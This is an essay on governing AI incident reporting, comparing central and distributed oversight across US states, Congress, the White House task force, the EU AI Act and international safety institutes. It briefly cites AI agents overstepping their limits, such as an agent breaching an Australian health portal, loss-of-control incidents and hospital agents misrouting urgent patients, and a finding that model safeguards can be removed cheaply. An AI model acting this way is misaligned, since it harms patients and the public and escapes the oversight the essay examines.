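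### What a central body does better

These arguments leave out harm to people outside a regulator's territory. When OpenAI's agent breached an Australian health portal, the victims could not vote in California. An agency that answers to one population will tend to give less weight to harm elsewhere, and only a body with wider responsibilities will take all of the harm into account.

Competition is another problem for separate overseers. Two developers might both prefer to spend an extra month on safeguards, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. In the calculation, this competition increases each developer's bias. A rule that binds both removes the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but binding only one makes it worse.

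A central body can also see patterns that nobody else can. Suppose ten regulators each normally receive 16 reports a month about AI agents misplacing hospital bookings, and a faulty update adds 30 reports across the country. Each regulator then receives 19 on average. Chance alone typically moves a count of 16 by about 4, so none of them would notice. A central body that pools the reports would expect 160, give or take about 13, and would receive 190. An increase of more than two standard deviations is a good reason to ask whether the hospitals use the same AI model.

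Finally, a single reporting address is easier to find. OpenAI sent its warning about the Australian breach to a general public inbox, and a small hospital with a misbehaving AI agent may not know which of several regulators to tell.

A shared office could receive and pool reports without having any power over developers, but binding rivals to the same rule requires a common authority. In a race between countries, that authority would have to be international, and a national agency would solve only part of the problem.

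### Polycentric governance

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage without a single overseer. She and her husband, Vincent Ostrom, developed the idea of a polycentric system, in which many centres of authority make their own decisions but take account of one another. In the 1970s her group compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrols and answering calls, while crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale.

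In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In those that lasted, users knew who had rights to the resource, monitored one another, and punished repeated offences more severely than first ones. Larger systems had several layers of organisation.

Ostrom's cases are poor evidence that AI companies would regulate themselves well. People who overfish damage their own livelihood and can be seen by their neighbours, whereas an AI developer with weak safeguards mostly endangers other people and works in private. The small number of frontier developers should still make it easier for them to watch one another. Whether they would regulate themselves well matters in practice because Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry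 leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom recognised that polycentric systems can fail through leakage, inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming the system and free riding. In AI, leakage might mean that a developer moves its riskiest tests to a country that does not require incident reports. Free riding might mean that a small country leaves all testing to the UK and the US.

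Overlapping regulators are a weaker backup for one another when their rules have the same gaps. If three regulators each have an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous practice, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. But California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions, so an incident that falls outside one law will usually fall outside all three. The EU is a better backup because its rules differ. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which did not meet California's threshold.

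Sources outside government also matter. GovAI notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. A system that relied on a single reporting channel would have lost most of these sources.

There is also a democratic argument for spreading authority. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone will feel AI's effects and should have a part in governing it. It cites polls in which Americans trust state and local government more than federal government. The argument is persuasive for decisions about how AI is used, such as whether a city should let a tool recommend who gets welfare. It is less helpful for deciding which laboratory test best predicts whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon.

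The chapter also points out that most proposals assume a central organisation controls each AI system, an assumption that open models do not fit. It cites a finding by the non-profit Palisade Research that removing the safeguards from even the biggest model cost around $200. Agents are also spreading quickly. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's Muse, a system for agents released in September 2026, soon reached more than four million users. If 1% of them reported one mistake a month, an agency would receive over 40,000 reports each month. It could not supervise each user directly, so it would depend on the people nearest to the agents.

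### Washington and the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft targeted laws on how companies develop AI models and left laws on how those models are used to the states. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have overridden, among other laws, a Californian requirement to publish summaries of training data, which applies to start-ups as well as large developers.

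After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors replaced the frontier AI parts of the draft with the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. The Commerce Department would gain an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would receive the developers' reports of serious incidents. The bill would also override less state law than the June draft. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules.

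*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

| Proposal | What the federal government would gain | What the states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | National rules for frontier developers | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
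| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Less than under the June draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and the power to block unsafe models | State AI laws |

The June draft's distinction between development and use fits Hayek's argument well. States license hospitals and hear from their patients, but they have no special knowledge of how developers train AI models. Under a single federal rule, developers would also avoid writing nearly identical documents for three states.

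The better argument for state laws is that states try out new policies. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act would now require audits nationally. If Congress had overridden all state AI laws in 2025, it would have had fewer examples to copy. States can also enforce their laws when federal officials do nothing. Linford reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, and a broad federal override might prevent such suits.

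LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It preferred a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Developers would also have nobody to report to for a while if Congress cancelled the states' reporting duties before the new federal office could read reports. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

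In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to remain, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### The White House task force

Oversight within the federal government is also divided among agencies. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a Treasury office that shares cyber threat information with banks and coordinates their response to incidents. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA determines which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Wilson Sonsini expects this process to operate as a classified intelligence function rather than under public rules.

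The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could bring this work together. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael's reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Michael discussed progress on national standards for incident reports at a meeting on 12 November, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

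A national channel would make it easier to connect incidents at different companies, and officials with security clearances can handle details that a state office might not be able to protect. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they stated no penalty. For now the task force is like the agency that receives advice from a biased developer and cannot check it.

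Putting the channel in the Department of War also affects which problems it is likely to catch. Michael's officials will recognise a hacked power station as urgent, but they may have little interest in a hospital agent that sends stroke patients to the back of the queue. The department also buys AI systems, so a developer that reports an embarrassing failure would be reporting it to a possible customer. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Under Secretary of Commerce would run a second federal channel, and Congress would have to specify how the two should work together.

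The White House is also trying to make voluntary reports less risky. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a December memo that gives federal agencies a year to encourage cyber threat reports by easing companies' liability.

### Brussels and the national authorities

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives the AI Office in Brussels sole responsibility for general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on them. The same division would suit the hospital's agent. If the hospital were in Belgium, a Belgian authority could visit it and question its staff, and the AI Office could question the developer.

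The weak point is the connection between the national authority and the AI Office. Suppose the Belgian authority suspects that a new version of the AI model caused the missed calls. Under Article 75 of the Act, it must first make every appropriate effort to get the information itself. It can then ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If 20 hospitals each miss nine urgent callers a week, about 770 more callers could fail to reach a nurse during those 30 days. With a standing right to see the developer's change notices, the authority could get the information much faster.

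Reports have a quicker route from national authorities to the Commission. Once the high-risk rules apply, these authorities will have to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident reported to them under Article 73. The Commission could then notice that hospitals in Belgium, Spain and Poland had the same problem, provided the reports identify the underlying AI model.

### The network of AI institutes

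No body has authority over AI developers everywhere. The closest thing to a common forum for testers is an international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods so that results from different countries are broadly comparable. But membership does not give an institute the power to demand information from a foreign developer, and China was not a founding member.

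The network could play a modest role in responding to incidents without a treaty. Australia and the United States are both founding members, so an American official who had known about the breach of the Australian health portal could have telephoned the Australian institute the same day. Members could promise to pass on any warning that concerns another member's territory. This would help only if companies promptly reported incidents to at least one institute, which most of their current legal duties do not require.

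### Should a company report once or many times?

A single event can trigger several reports. Suppose an attacker makes the Belgian hospital's agent send out patients' records. EU data protection law gives the hospital 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. EU cybersecurity law may require an early warning to another authority within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The AI Act may also require the vendor to report. The United States has a similar problem with cyber incidents in general. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements administered by 22 agencies.

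If five reports take six hours each, staff spend 30 hours on them in the same week they are trying to repair the system. A large developer can spare the time more easily than a hospital can. Duplicate reports also mislead regulators. If five authorities each count the same eight incidents and someone adds up their figures, the total is 40.

If a report goes to only one office, that office may ignore it because it is busy or unwilling to act. If each office has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious incident, three offices that read the report independently have a 0.8% chance of all overlooking it. A company could file once and still reach every responsible authority if a shared office automatically copied the report to them.

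There are precedents for this. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents requires federal agencies to pass the reports they receive to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 24 hours. Companies can skip reporting to CISA if they already give another agency much the same information and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under several EU laws.

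For AI, the first notice could be short enough to send to everyone. It would include the model's name and version, what happened and when, and a contact. Technical details that could help an attacker would go only to the authorities able to use them. A shared case number would stop anyone from counting the same event twice.

Regulators also need legal permission to share reports, and the reports have to stay confidential after they are shared. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. If it sent one to a state with no such exemption, a journalist or a competitor might be able to get it there. Regulators could settle this before an incident in a standing agreement that also sets how long each of them may keep the details.

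Sharing reports may also make them less candid. If a report goes to five authorities and one of them can impose a heavy fine, the company's lawyers will write all of it with that authority in mind. Serious incidents should still be reported to everyone, because victims and regulators need to act. Near misses could be reported to a separate body that cannot punish anyone, as pilots report theirs to NASA.
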